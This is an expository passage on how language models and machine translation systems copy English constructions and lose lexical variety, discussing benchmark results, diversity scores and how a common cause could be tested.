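A system may also choose a form because it resembles one in the source text or in the language that dominates its training data. The French for "I play the cello" is "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello". "Je joue le violoncelle" copies the English construction and is wrong.

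CALQUE, a benchmark from November 2026, measures how readily language models accept such copies. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, built it from groups of four sentences:

| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| French construction | Je joue du violoncelle. | I play of the cello. |
| English construction | Je joue le violoncelle. | I play the cello. |

The benchmark has 5,583 sentence pairs in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. They cover body parts, everyday activities and the senses. Native speakers checked that the natural version was better.

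CALQUE tests which sentence a language model finds more probable, not how it translates. For a sentence S of length |S|, the score is

SLOR(S) = [log P(S) − log P₁(S)] / |S|

where P₁(S) is the probability one would expect from the frequencies of the individual words alone. Subtracting it means that a model can't favour "le violoncelle" simply because *le* is a more common word than *du*.

Nakai and colleagues tested 39 models, 28 of them trained mainly on English. These generally preferred the natural version in English, but much less consistently in the other languages. Models with more training in another language did better in that language. Model size made little difference.

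Weakness in the other languages could have produced this pattern without any influence from English, so the researchers added a control in Japanese. They compared natural Japanese sentences with copies of constructions from each of the other six languages. For example, Japanese speakers describe a fly in one's eye with a sentence that literally means "A fly is entering eye", while the copy of the English construction describes the speaker as "having" a fly. Models had more trouble rejecting copies from English than from the other languages, which general weakness in Japanese can't easily explain.

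This is good evidence for an influence from English that word frequency doesn't explain, but it doesn't show how the influence arises. Nakai and colleagues point out that they didn't separate it from the effects of translated text in the training data. If Japanese web pages contain many clumsy translations from English, a model could have learned the copied constructions from Japanese text. And as with other contrastive pairs, a model that gives the wrong sentence a higher probability may never generate it.

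In translation, overgeneralisation and interference sometimes predict different errors. A system that overgeneralises should choose the form most common in the target language, while interference favours the form closest to the source, even if it is rare in the target language. The cello sentence can't distinguish them, because the literal construction, a verb followed directly by *le* and a noun, is also very common in French. Testers would need examples in which the literal construction is the less frequent one.

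### Whether language models still lose variety

Shterionov and colleagues had four models translate 1,000 English sentences from each of three genres, news, poetry and literature, into Dutch. The table gives the MTLD scores. mBART is an older model that needs no prompt, and the other three are language models from 2024 and 2025.

| MTLD | News | Poetry | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written Dutch | 103.2 | 182.6 | 131.4 |
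| mBART | 97.2 | 122.8 | 117.0 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 103.9 | 152.2 | 127.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100.8 | 159.2 | 127.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 104.2 | 162.4 | 132.5 |

The language models came close to the human texts in news and literature. All three had a slightly lower type-token ratio than the human texts in news and a slightly higher one in literature. The gap in poetry is large, but there the Dutch was the original and the English a human translation, so machine translations are being compared with original poems.

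Jamba ran at a temperature of 0 and GPT-4o at 1, yet their scores for news and literature were similar. This is weak evidence that sampling isn't decisive, because the models differ in many other ways.

Volkart and Bouillon (2026), in *Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, measured word translation entropy in English–French translations, which is the entropy of the different translations of each source word. For *also* in Vanmassenhove's data, it would fall from 0.52 in the original Spanish to 0.17 in the Transformer's output, with base-2 logarithms. Volkart and Bouillon found no real change in a widely used neural system between 2024 and 2026. A version based on a language model was slightly more varied but still showed strong signs of overgeneralisation. Both followed the English sentence structure about as closely as before.

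The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a translation can have a rich vocabulary overall and still render *also* the same way every time. Loss of variety therefore seems to persist in individual word choices, even where it no longer shows up in scores for a whole text. We can't infer much from either study about the strongest models of late 2026.

A comparison with one human text can also miss a loss of variety across many texts. If ten translators each favour a different word for *also*, each translation is repetitive but the ten together are varied. One model translating all ten books might use several words for *also* in every book, but the same ones each time. Shterionov and colleagues found that a simple classifier could generally pick out the human texts more reliably than it could tell the three language models apart, which suggests that the models' translations resemble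 one another.

### What would show a cause

The experiments show that many systems use fewer words and forms than human translators, and that a correct translation needs some of the missing forms. This makes a common cause plausible but doesn't prove there is one. The 2021 Transformers had the most varied endings and the best BLEU scores of the three types. Less overgeneralisation may have improved their translations, or they may just have been better models in both respects.

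Changing the tendency itself is more informative. In *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation*, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model, extra reward during training for varied translations from Turkish and German into English. Both lexical richness and translation quality rose. Scourneau, of the University of Mons, used only prompts asking for revisions of machine-translated French editorials. The revisions were more varied in words and syntax, usually most of all when the prompt imposed the fewest constraints. Both results suggest that the models could already produce many of the missing words.

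*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer models trained to follow instructions write less varied English news than older models without that training. The study didn't involve translation, but it suggests that this training, as well as word frequency, may make a model's output less varied.

To show that overgeneralisation causes the grammatical errors, a tester would have to reduce overgeneralisation without supplying any new information about the sentence, then count errors of number, gender and aspect. Each test sentence would need enough information to determine the correct translation, as "She said: I am happy" does. If the grammatical errors became rarer along with the overuse of *también*, the case for a common cause would be much stronger. If synonyms of *también* reappeared but the grammatical errors did not become rarer, those errors would need separate explanations.
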